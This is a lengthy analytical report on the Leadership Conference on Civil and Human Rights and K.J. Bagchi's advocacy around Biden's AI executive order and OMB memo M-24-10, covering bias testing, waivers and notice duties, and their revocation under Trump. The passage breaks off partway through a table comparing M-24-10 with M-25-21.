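# K.J. Bagchi and the Leadership Conference on Biden's AI executive order, its OMB guidance and their revocation under Trump

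## Bagchi, the Leadership Conference and the federal AI rules of 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's first broad set of instructions on artificial intelligence. Five months later the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies manage technology, issued memo M-24-10, which told agencies what they had to do before relying on AI in decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his OMB replaced the memo that April. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which brings together over 240 national organisations, wrote to the White House before the order, commented on the draft memo and responded to Trump's later measures. It did its AI work through its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, where Koustubh "K.J."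 Bagchi was vice president while agencies were putting the Biden rules into practice.

### The coalition, the Center and Bagchi

The Leadership Conference has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957, according to *Vice President, Center for Civil Rights and Technology*, its advertisement for the job Bagchi took. Its sister body, the Education Fund, has done research and public education since 1969. The Education Fund launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology on 7 September 2023 as a place where civil rights groups, unions, academics and companies could work on AI policy (Leadership Conference Education Fund, *Leadership Conference Education Fund Announces Its "Center for Civil Rights and Technology"*, 2023). The two organisations run it jointly. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy,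 became senior adviser to Maya Wiley, who heads both organisations. An advisory council followed in April 2024, with members from the AFL-CIO, UnidosUS, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups (Axios, *Civil rights group taps AI advisory council*, 2024).

Bagchi, a lawyer, had worked in public policy for more than ten years before he joined the Center. According to his profile at the think tank New America, *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, he re-established the programme on technology, telecommunications and media at Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, a civil rights organisation, where he was senior counsel. He then worked on platform accountability and privacy at New America's Open Technology Institute, and later became vice president of technology policy at the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The Leadership Conference (2023) announced him as the Center's vice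 president on 6 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order and during OMB's comment period on the draft memo.

It is harder to establish when Bagchi left. He signed a post as vice president in October 2024. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer spoke for the Center as its senior director on 23 July 2025, in a statement from the Leadership Conference (2025). By 18 September 2025 she was signing as vice president, in a letter to Congress from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology (2025). She still held that title in May 2026, when Hendrix (2026) interviewed her at the Center's annual convening in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*. She was therefore promoted between July and September 2025. Bagchi may have left earlier, since a senior director can speak for an office whether or not it has a vice president.

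Two web pages confuse the dates of Bagchi's jobs. The Leadership Conference's undated staff page, *Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi*, still listed him as the Center's vice president in August 2026, almost a year after Montoya-Boyer had begun to use that title, probably because nobody had taken the page down. An American Bazaar item about a podcast interview also calls him the Center's vice president, but says he joined the Chamber of Progress in early 2025. The Chamber job came first, since the November 2023 announcement already lists it among his past posts.

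### What an order and a memo can bind

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given them, but it cannot on its own create new duties for companies, states or cities. The next president can also withdraw it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, recorded in a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), left independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, out of its definition of "agency", and he could only encourage them to act.

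An OMB memo ranks below an executive order. Young (2024), writing as OMB's director in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, said that M-24-10 governed only agencies' own use of AI and did not "create rights or obligations for the public". Someone whom a federal system wrongly refused a benefit could not have sued on the memo alone. However, the memo covered more agencies than the order did, because Young also based it on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act, whose definition of an agency includes the independent regulators.

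In his October 2024 post *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, Bagchi wrote that the order covered only federal agencies and their purchases of AI, not private companies or state and local governments. This is about right for safeguards against discrimination, but it is too narrow as a description of the whole order, because Biden placed one set of duties directly on private firms.

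### Executive Order 14110

Those duties applied to the largest models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. The term meant broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe how they protected their model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make a model work) and share the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws.

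Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

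Thresholds like these have little to do with civil rights, because a model that screens tenants or flags benefit claims can be far too small to have triggered the reporting requirement.

Section 7 of the order, on equity and civil rights, was the part relevant to such systems. Biden told the Attorney General to convene the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days and to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, predictive policing and forensic analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan on automated systems in state and local benefit programmes, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. The Agriculture Department had to issue guidance on the benefits it funds. The Labor Department had to issue guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted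 hiring, and the housing department had to issue guidance for landlords and others on tenant screening.

In nearly all of this, Biden asked for reports, plans and guidance on how existing law applied. Where the independent regulators had the power to do more, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did over lenders' underwriting models, he again only encouraged them to act. The operative safeguards came from section 10.1, which gave OMB 150 days to issue binding guidance on the government's own use of AI. He said the guidance should include, "where appropriate", public consultation, checks on data quality, assessment and mitigation of disparate impact (the disadvantage that a rule or tool neutral on its face can cause a protected group), notice, continuous monitoring, and human consideration of adverse decisions.

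### How M-24-10 worked

OMB published a draft memo on 1 November 2023 and took comments until 5 December, according to its reply to commenters, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The Leadership Conference was among the commenters. Young signed the final memo on 28 March 2024, the last day of the 150-day deadline.

Each agency had to name a Chief AI Officer, who could be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, with significant expertise in AI. The officer coordinated the agency's AI work, advised its head and was responsible for its compliance. Each agency also had to publish an annual inventory of its AI uses. From 2024, the inventories had to identify uses that affected rights or safety and report on their risks, including risks of inequitable outcomes. The Defense Department did not have to list individual uses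 but had to publish aggregate figures. The intelligence agencies were exempt from the inventory.

Everything else depended on whether a use of AI fell into one of two categories. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision that concerned a specific person or entity and had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity in fields such as housing, credit and employment, or access to government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

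To stop agencies from arguing over every case, Young attached two lists of purposes that OMB presumed to qualify. The rights list included facial recognition and crime forecasting by law enforcement, risk assessments in immigration and asylum cases, tenant screening, hiring and firing, credit scoring, the detection of benefit fraud and recommendations on child custody. The safety list included dams, electrical grids and medical diagnosis. OMB stated that no system was too simple to count as AI, so the memo covered small models that fell below the order's computing thresholds. But OMB excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so the memo would not apply if an agency wrongly cut off benefits using a hand-coded formula.

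For AI in either category, the agency had to follow minimum practices. Before using a system, it had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality. It also had to test the system in conditions close to real ones and have the results reviewed by an office within the agency that had not helped build the system. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the human review and testing at least once a year, train the staff who acted on its output and publish a plain-language description of it.

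Rights-impacting AI carried further duties. The agency had to:

- check whether the model used protected traits such as race or age, and whether other data could stand in for them;
- measure whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using it for decisions if it could not adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination;
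- consult the communities affected;
- notify people of adverse decisions that the AI had contributed to, and give them a route to a human who could reconsider;
- let people opt out in favour of a human, except in uses such as fraud detection and criminal investigation.

Phrases like "where practicable" and "consistent with applicable law" qualify several of these requirements. The duty to notify addresses a complaint Bagchi made in his podcast interview. The American Bazaar quotes him describing a job applicant who gets a rejection email at 3 a.m. and cannot tell whether a machine was responsible. M-24-10 would have helped that applicant only if the employer was a federal agency.

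Agencies could avoid or postpone the minimum practices in several ways. After a documented risk assessment, a Chief AI Officer could determine that a use on OMB's lists did not meet the definition. If a use did meet it, the officer could waive one or more practices by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably hamper "critical agency operations". That phrase can be read broadly, and the official who applied it also had the job of promoting AI within the agency. The officer could not delegate either decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency had to recertify the decision each year and, so far as law and policy allowed, publish a summary with the reasons. An agency that needed more time could ask OMB for a nonrenewable extension of up to a year.

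From the start, the memo did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow its minimum practices. Other agencies could skip the practices when testing a product solely to decide whether to buy it. They also did not have to make the practices a condition of federal grants, which left a large gap because states administer many benefits with federal money.

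Counted from 28 March 2024, the main deadlines fell as follows.

| Date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | Name a Chief AI Officer; the largest agencies also convene an AI governance board |
| 24 September 2024 | Publish a compliance plan, or state that they neither use nor expect to use covered AI |
| Before 15 October 2024 | Ask OMB for any extension |
| 1 December 2024 | Apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI; publish summaries of determinations and waivers |
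| 28 March 2025 | Publish an AI strategy (largest agencies only) |

The deadline that mattered most to the coalition, 1 December 2024, came seven weeks before Trump revoked the order.

### Where the ideas came from

Bagchi's post traces the rules to the *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*, which the Leadership Conference and other groups issued in 2014 and updated in 2020. The original five principles were an end to high-tech profiling, fairness in automated decisions, respect for constitutional principles, individual control over personal information, and protection from inaccurate data. Bagchi sees these reflected in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022, then in the executive order and, through it, in the OMB guidance, as principles "develop into policy and policy into practice".

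The nonbinding Blueprint called for safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. In section 10.1 of his executive order, Biden wrote that the practices he wanted from OMB derived from the Blueprint and from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. OMB then made most of the Blueprint's principles into duties in M-24-10, except for data privacy, which it left largely to existing federal policies.

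The claim that the coalition's 2014 work influenced the 2022 Blueprint rests on their similarity and Bagchi's word. Both call for fairness in automated decisions, but many academics and advocates were asking for similar things in those years, so the overlap doesn't show that one drew on the other. The coalition and the Blueprint's makers did have close ties by 2023. Nelson had gone from the office that published the Blueprint to advising Wiley, and the Leadership Conference's job description for the vice president included advancing the Blueprint's principles through proposals to Congress and the executive branch.

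### Who spoke for the organisation

The same job description includes writing or editing public comments and coalition letters, so Bagchi very likely contributed to much of what the Center produced in his time, though the wording may not be his. He signed the October 2024 post, and the podcast remarks are his own. The comments that the coalition sent to OMB in December 2023 list him as a contact, but the positions in them are the organisation's.

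Most of the other statements came from colleagues. Wiley spoke at the Center's launch in September 2023, before Bagchi's appointment, and remained the organisation's main voice. Mariah Wildgen, a staff member, issued some of the later responses. In July 2025 Montoya-Boyer responded to Trump's AI Action Plan and his order on AI procurement. She also signed the September 2025 letter on state AI laws and wrote the opening letter of *Our Tech, Our Future* (2026), an essay collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. The Center notes in the collection that the essayists' opinions are their own. By 18 September 2025 at the latest, Montoya-Boyer led the office that issued the Center's statements, so statements from then on are evidence of the coalition's views rather than Bagchi's.

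## Proof that an AI system works fairly before an agency uses it

The Leadership Conference wanted agencies to show that an AI system was safe and effective before they used it, and it held that a discriminatory system could not be effective. It demanded this of the White House in August 2023 and of OMB that December. OMB included much of it in M-24-10 but let agencies judge their own evidence.

### The case for testing first

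The demand appears in The Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, which nine organisations signed, including the NAACP and UnidosUS. They announced the letter on 4 August 2023 in The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public* (2023), three months before Bagchi's appointment. The groups asked Biden to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients, with agency plans due in 90 days and full compliance within a year. They wanted no exemption for law enforcement or national security, and they warned that OMB guidance would not be enough by itself. Industry groups were divided over whether the Blueprint should bind the government, according to Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023). Biden left the Blueprint nonbinding and told OMB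 to write the safeguards.

The coalition developed the argument in The Leadership Conference's *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023), which it sent on 5 December with 38 other organisations. Bagchi and Frank Torres, a civil rights and technology fellow, were the contacts. Put together, the letter and the comments make this case:

1. An agency that funds, buys or uses an AI system is responsible for making sure that it works and suits its purpose.
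2. A system that works has to work for everyone.
3. A biased system therefore does not work. In the words of the letter, "AI systems that are biased are broken and not fit for purpose".
4. Automated systems are more likely to harm people who already face discrimination, and those people often lack the means to respond afterwards.
5. So the agency should test for bias before it uses a system, and should not use one that fails.

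In August the groups listed "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory" as three conditions. By December the coalition had made the third part of the other two, telling OMB that no definition of "safe and effective" was meaningful unless it explicitly covered discrimination. Treating fairness as part of performance makes it harder for an agency to trade one against the other, and it means that a vendor who reports only overall accuracy has not finished testing the system.

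Suppose a tool screens 10,000 valid benefit claims, 9,000 from one ethnic group and 1,000 from another. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the larger group's claims (180) and 12 per cent of the smaller group's (120). The overall error rate is only 3 per cent, but claims from the smaller group are six times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Claudia Ruiz of UnidosUS gave a real example in *Centering Tech and AI on Civil Rights*, a Leadership Conference podcast episode on which Bagchi also appeared. Researchers at Duke University Hospital built an algorithm for early detection of childhood sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its output suggested that Latino children developed sepsis more slowly than white children, when they were actually waiting longer to see a doctor. The bias here was an error, and a dangerous one, so the third premise fits this case well.

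It fits less well where a model correctly reports a difference between groups. If past discrimination has left one group with less savings, a credit model can predict defaults accurately for everyone and still lead to more refusals for that group. Whether such a model is "broken" depends on what one thinks a lending decision is for, which an accuracy test can't settle. The coalition partly acknowledged the problem when it asked OMB for guidance on "acceptable testing and tolerances" for judging fairness. OMB's memo told agencies to look for "significant disparities" but gave no numerical threshold, leaving them to decide what was significant.

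Agencies might also lack the data to test for racial disparities, which requires knowing or estimating people's race. Some commenters warned that the rules on collecting information would hinder this testing, while others did not want agencies to collect more information. The Office of Management and Budget responded by focusing on data that agencies could already access easily. An agency with poor demographic records could therefore do what was practical and still learn little about disparities.

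As evidence of harm, the coalition cited research and journalism on nine sectors, from tenant screening to policing. Much of this concerns private companies or local police, which the memo did not govern, but one study measured racial disparities in federal tax audits. Upturn, a research and advocacy group that wanted similar rules, testified that testing had identified ways to reduce the disparities in the models used to select people for audit. This is the best evidence for the coalition's position, because the testing identified remedies as well as a fault. However, the researchers tested models that were already in use, while the coalition wanted testing done before use.

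### What OMB accepted and refused

OMB received 208 written submissions on its draft. Its published reply grouped them by theme without naming the commenters, so readers cannot tell from it which changes the coalition brought about. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the memo to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia. The table compares the coalition's main requests with the final text.

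| What the coalition asked for | What the final memo provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal of a waiver to another senior official | No appeal; the Chief AI Officer could revoke a waiver and had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly | Refused |
| Waivers that expire | No expiry, but yearly recertification | Partly met |
| Publication of waivers | A public summary of each waiver and its reasons, where law and policy allowed | Met |
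| A public right to ask that a use be classed as rights-impacting | No such procedure | Refused |
| Coverage of federal grants to state and local governments | Encouragement to consider the minimum practices when setting grant criteria | Refused |
| Notice and remedies in public benefits that satisfy due process, and best practices for benefit programmes | Existing legal duties stayed in force; no guidance specific to benefits | Partly met |
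| Inventories that the public can understand, and annual progress reports | Plain-language entries for covered AI; no annual progress report | Partly met |
| Accessible systems, and disabled people on AI teams | Accessible notices and opt-outs, and general checks for protected groups; no requirement on teams | Partly met |
| Regular programmes of public consultation | Consultation on rights-impacting uses; continuing feedback encouraged only | Partly met |

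OMB said it had added the yearly recertification and public summaries of waivers because commenters thought Chief AI Officers had too much discretion. Upturn had raised the same worry. The additions made waivers easier to criticise, but the memo set out no procedure for OMB or anyone else to reverse one. The coalition had also asked that officers consider less harmful alternatives before granting a waiver, but the memo did not require this.

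The refusal to let the public challenge a classification matters because the duty to consult affected communities applied only to AI classified as rights-impacting. If an agency wrongly decided that a tool fell outside that category, the people the tool affected had no established way to object.

OMB said it could not cover grants because the statutes and the executive order behind the memo were about agencies' own use of AI. The coalition had argued that the draft's provisions on notice and remedy fell below the minimum that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires for public benefits. OMB answered that the memo added to existing duties rather than replacing them, and that a single notice rule would not suit every kind of government decision. That protects claimants' existing rights but gives agencies little help in working out what those rights require when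 software has made the recommendation.

The coalition's request and OMB's final memo are closest in wording on a smaller point. The coalition wanted agencies to be required to use AI on problems such as accessibility, health disparities and food insecurity. In the memo, OMB encouraged but did not require them to use it to make services more accessible, reduce food insecurity and improve public health. In its reply, OMB described this passage as an addition, and the coalition probably had some influence on it.

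The central demand was testing before use, and Young wrote that agencies "must" do it. But she wrote only that they "should" not use a system if the tests fail to show that it will deliver its benefits and that its risks are under control. If an agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it "must" stop using the system for decisions. The August letter had also called for independent assessments with results in plain language. But under M-24-10 the independent reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, and the agency did not have to publish the assessment.

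### A benefit claim under the memo

OMB presumed that AI used in deciding eligibility for critical government services was rights-impacting. A federal agency that paid a benefit directly and wanted to buy a tool that flags claims for denial would therefore start by assuming that all the minimum practices applied.

Before launch, the agency's staff would have to write down what the tool was for and how they would measure its benefit, perhaps by shorter waits. They would record where the data came from and whether it represented the people who claim. If the vendor would not hand over the model, they would still have to test it, for example by feeding it cases and observing the results. In the earlier illustration, they should discover at this stage that the tool wrongly flags 2 per cent of one group's claims and 12 per cent of another's. They would also check whether something like a postcode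 was acting as a proxy for race. They would have to reduce the gap if it led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They would also have to seek the views of claimants or groups that represent them, and an office that had not helped develop the tool would review the documentation.

When the claimant dealt with the service, the agency would have to tell her that it used AI, where feasible before the tool did anything that significantly affected her, and show her how to find the public documentation. If the tool then led to a denial, the agency would have to notify her, give her a way to contact it and tell her about any right of appeal. It would have to give her an explanation only if another rule already required one.

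If the claimant contested the denial, a human would have to consider her case, where practicable. Young did not say who, and she did not bar the caseworker who had accepted the flag from doing the review, although an agency's own appeals rules might. She let agencies use their existing appeals process and asked for "timely" consideration without setting a deadline. The claimant could also ask for a human to handle her claim from the start, again where practicable, unless the agency used the tool solely against fraud. Even if it did, she would normally be entitled to notice of the denial, since Young gave a finding of fraud as an example of a decision that required notice.

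The Chief AI Officer could take much of this away. Suppose the appeals office already has a long backlog. The officer assesses the risks of this particular tool and concludes in writing that notices about AI would bring in more appeals than the office could handle, and so would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer could then waive the notice, the human review or both without anyone else's approval. The claimant could learn of the waiver from the agency's yearly summary, if she knew to look. She would keep any rights to notice and a hearing under the Constitution and the benefit's own statute, but those do not necessarily entitle her to know that software was involved.

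The officer could also exempt a tool from all the minimum practices for rights-impacting AI by deciding that it did not meet the definition. OMB's list of presumed uses included tools that "significantly influence" an outcome, but the definition required the output to be "a principal basis" for the decision. If a caseworker signs each denial, the officer might determine that the flag influenced the decision without being a principal basis for it. The coalition had asked for more certainty about how officers would make these exclusions. OMB required agencies to document them and publish a summary, but left the distinction between influence and principal basis as vague as before.

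The coalition told OMB that state and local governments make most public benefits decisions, which the memo did not cover.

### Harm that people cannot see

Bagchi's interviews help explain why the coalition cared so much about notice. On the Leadership Conference's podcast in January 2024, he said that civil rights claims require people to show actual harm, and that with automated tools "you don't know sometimes". The job applicant with the 3 a.m. rejection in the interview that The American Bazaar reported has this problem.

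To bring a discrimination claim, that applicant would usually need to know that software had shaped the decision and that it treated people like the applicant worse than others. The applicant would learn of the software's role from a notice, and without one would have little reason to ask for a review or see a lawyer. A human reviewer can then correct an individual mistake, such as a misread employment date, without anyone having to prove discrimination.

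Neither safeguard shows whether the system rejects one group more often, because a single rejection looks the same either way. Finding out takes a large set of decisions, which usually only the employer or the vendor has. Bagchi's example therefore supports testing at least as strongly as it supports notice. It also explains why the coalition did not want to rely on lawsuits after the fact.

On 10 April 2024, two weeks after OMB issued the memo, he again discussed the state of federal civil rights action on AI in a 33-minute interview for In AI We Trust?'s *Encoding Justice* (2024). The interview also covered deepfakes, elections and privacy.

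### How the coalition and the ACLU judged the memo

Wiley welcomed M-24-10 on the day OMB released it. In The Leadership Conference's *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future*, she said it put the Blueprint's principles into practice and that the coalition was pleased to see civil rights priorities in it. She promised to monitor how agencies carried it out and to work with Congress on rules for commercial AI. She did not mention the requests that OMB had refused. Later in 2024, the Center returned to two of the disputed issues in The Leadership Conference's *Building an AI Future That Is Safe for All of Us*, saying it would watch how agencies used waivers and whether the guidance applied to grants and other funding for states.

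The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was less enthusiastic. Its senior policy counsel, Cody Venzke, called the memo "an important step, but only a step". The ACLU praised the broad range of covered uses and the new transparency about waivers, but objected that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. It noted that intelligence agencies were bringing AI into decisions about whom to surveil, whom to add to watchlists and even whom to target with lethal weapons.

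The objection is strongest on national security, where the memo required least even though the stakes for an individual can be highest. OMB replied to similar comments that it could not cover these systems because Biden had excluded them in the order and planned a separate memorandum for them. Some commenters feared that agencies would use the national security label to shield immigration or policing tools. OMB answered that federal law limits which systems qualify.

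The ACLU's case is weaker on law enforcement. OMB's list of presumed uses included facial recognition and crime forecasting, so federal law enforcement agencies generally had to test those tools like other agencies. But they could keep sensitive information out of the public inventory, delay notice during an investigation and refuse opt-outs in criminal cases. These exceptions mostly limited what outsiders could find out, which is still serious if one accepts Bagchi's point about hidden harm.

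The two organisations wanted similar things and differed mainly in emphasis. The Leadership Conference had also asked in August 2023 that there be no exemptions, and in a later post it counted the ACLU's statement among those supporting the memo. It meant to work with agencies on implementation, which may be why it began with praise.

### Whether safeguards slow useful adoption

Critics of the checks worried that they would keep good tools from the people who needed them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked OMB to consider the opportunity costs of the minimum practices, meaning the benefits that people forgo while an agency works through them. Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?* argues that bureaucratic process may be the biggest barrier, because developers end up building systems that follow rules when they should be improving results. In the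 benefits example, a tool that shortened waits would not help claimants while it was under review, and some of those claimants would be the poor or disabled people whom the coalition wanted to protect.

Stanford RegLab (2024), a group at Stanford Law School that works with agencies on technology, raised a narrower objection. Its letter of 30 November 2023 supported Chief AI Officers, technical hiring and real-world testing, according to Stanford Law School's *Policy Experts from SLS’s RegLab Provide Input to Congress and OMB*. The signatories objected to "one-size-fits-all" procedures for every government benefit or service. They feared that the rules would widen the gap between what the public and private sectors could do, according to Stanford HAI's *Responses to OMB's Request for Comment on Draft Policy Guidance*. One of them, Daniel Ho, had also worked on the tax audit study that the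 coalition cited, so there were people concerned about bias on both sides of the disagreement.

Another signatory was Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer. In *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, Pahlka (2024) told a Senate committee that whether AI improved services would not depend primarily on how much the government constrained it.

OMB made some concessions to its critics. It moved the deadline for the minimum practices from 1 August to 1 December 2024 after many commenters called the earlier date too aggressive. It also expected the work required to vary with how the AI was used, noting that testing a text summariser on news articles would be very different from testing it on veterans' benefit applications.

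In October 2024, Bagchi called the supposed conflict between safeguards and innovation "a false choice". He argued that people too often use the word innovation to mean corporate profits at the expense of rights, and that technical advances have succeeded only where people could trust them. He had earlier said on the coalition's podcast that something is not innovation if it leaves anyone behind. Drawing on his time at an industry association, he also said that companies claim they just want to know the rules, but they also want complying to be less of a burden.

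Bagchi's point about profits concerns what deserves to be called innovation, so a critic could accept it and still think that an impact assessment takes too long. Evidence could support his claim about trust, but he offered none. The claim is also too sweeping as he put it, because people use plenty of technology they distrust, such as social media. He could have made a stronger case with the tax audit research, in which testing led to ways of improving a system. The coalition also told OMB that the practices reflected "responsible AI principles" that many companies had adopted. That suggests the burden was bearable, although adopting a principle is much easier than running the tests.

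"False choice" is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that safeguards always hold technology back, but it does not address RegLab's concern that a procedure worthwhile in one programme might not be worthwhile in another.

The critics offered little measurement either. Foundation for American Innovation's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* conceded that it was difficult to know in the abstract whether the framework would speed adoption or slow it, and urged OMB to evaluate it periodically and adjust. The proposal was sensible, but there was little time to try it, because the minimum practices took effect in December 2024 and M-25-21 replaced the memo four months later. More flexible rules can be harder to implement consistently, however. Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that the discretion M-25-21 gives agencies has had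 this effect, and the tailored rules that RegLab wanted might well have had it too.

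## Safeguards that rest on an executive order, and what the revocation changed

OMB could replace M-24-10 so soon because most of its safeguards were not in any statute. On the day Biden signed the order behind the memo, Wiley said the country still needed a law.

### The case for a law

In The Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step, Comprehensive Legislation*, issued before Bagchi's appointment, Wiley called the order "a real step forward" but said "we must not allow it to be the only step". She wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive civil rights law that dealt with "unintentional, group based harms", also known as disparate impact. She also wanted the law to protect privacy and let the public see whether an AI system was safe to use. Nelson, her adviser, hoped to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the basis of federal regulation.

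In his post on the order's first anniversary, Bagchi called it "limited in scope and reach" because, unlike a law from Congress, it did not cover companies or state and local governments. He hoped federal purchasing would extend the safeguards, but he did not want to rely on it. He wrote that Congress had set up task forces and issued roadmaps but had "failed to pass meaningful AI safeguards".

Bagchi named five bills. He praised Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act most warmly, saying it contained "the very guardrails around AI we've been calling for". Senator Amy Klobuchar had three bills on deceptive AI content in elections: the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the AI Transparency in Elections Act and a bill to prepare election administrators for AI. Representatives Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, had introduced the Expanding AI Voices Act to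 diversify AI research and its workforce. As he described them, the other four bills had little to do with decisions about someone's job, home or benefits, so his case for legislation depended heavily on Markey's. He also urged Congress to include civil rights safeguards in the AI package it was discussing for the end of the year.

Bagchi did not warn that a new president might repeal the order, although Trump had promised during his campaign to do so, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). Perhaps Bagchi did not want a civil rights group to be seen commenting on a candidate's promise just before the election.

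The omission matters because the two weaknesses call for different laws. Congress can regulate companies if an order fails to reach them, but to keep the next president from cancelling the safeguards, it also has to write the rules for federal agencies into statute. Bagchi treated the agencies as already covered, but Trump later changed their rules.

### How the revocation worked

On 20 January 2025 Trump cancelled many of Biden's orders, including the one on AI, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He complained that diversity, equity and inclusion had corrupted federal institutions. Friedler and Selbst point out that the cancelled orders included two on equity, one of which supplied the definition of algorithmic discrimination in M-24-10.

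The revocation ended the order's own instructions, including the reporting duties on developers of the largest models. M-24-10 remained in effect because OMB, which had issued the memo, had not withdrawn it, and because the memo also rested on two statutes that Trump could not revoke. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes more generally that the repeal cancelled the order but did not deal with what agencies had already done under it. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley Rein, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), told clients to watch whether OMB would revoke or update the memo.

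The revocation did not immediately end the protections covering federal agencies' own use of AI, though some critics said it had. "With this order gone, these protections disappear," said Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, in Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy*.

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told his advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct American "AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March, to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on procurement "as necessary".

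If agencies could not immediately undo an action that the review had identified, Trump told them to provide "all available exemptions" from it until they could. M-24-10 already let Chief AI Officers waive its minimum practices, so an agency could have read this as encouragement to grant waivers. According to Route Fifty, Eric Gastfriend, who directs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told reporters that agencies had already frozen work on the previous administration's AI policies. M-24-10 stayed in force for 73 days after the revocation, but agency staff had little reason to put much effort into it.

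On 3 April 2025, Russell Vought, OMB's new director, rescinded M-24-10 and issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

### What the coalition did before April

The Leadership Conference does not seem to have issued a separate statement on the revocation of the AI order, and Bagchi's own reaction is unknown. Wiley was responding to many other actions by the administration that week. On 21 January, The Leadership Conference (2025) published her statement on the first-day orders and the January 6th pardons. In it she said that "abuse of power reigns". Two days later, in The Leadership Conference's *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division* (2025), she condemned another order, which reversed long-standing rules on equal opportunity.

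On 6 March, before OMB replaced M-24-10, the ACLU (2025) and 12 other organisations wrote to Vought to ask him to keep its public inventories, notices to people affected and minimum practices. The signatories included the Leadership Conference, the National Urban League and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The Leadership Conference signed as an organisation, so the letter is not evidence of Bagchi's personal views.

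The groups chose arguments that a Trump appointee might accept. They wrote that AI is ineffective and wastes taxpayers' money when it harms people's rights. They also reminded Vought that the inventories began with Trump's own Executive Order 13960 of 2020, in which he told agencies to use AI where the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks".

The groups argued that federal law mandated these provisions. That is true of the inventories, which the Advancing American AI Act requires, but only partly true of the minimum practices. In the AI in Government Act, Congress told OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact, but the passage the groups quoted does not require notice to individuals or a right to opt out. OMB could therefore drop the notice and opt-out provisions more easily than the inventories.

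### The two memos compared

The table sets out the main differences, taken from the texts of the two memos.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra duties for the first | A single "high-impact" category with one set of duties |
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real ones | Required, with a plan for reducing risks |
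| Impact assessment | Purpose, data, benefits and risks; benefits should meaningfully outweigh risks | Purpose, data, benefits, costs and effects on civil rights; signature of the official who accepts the risk |
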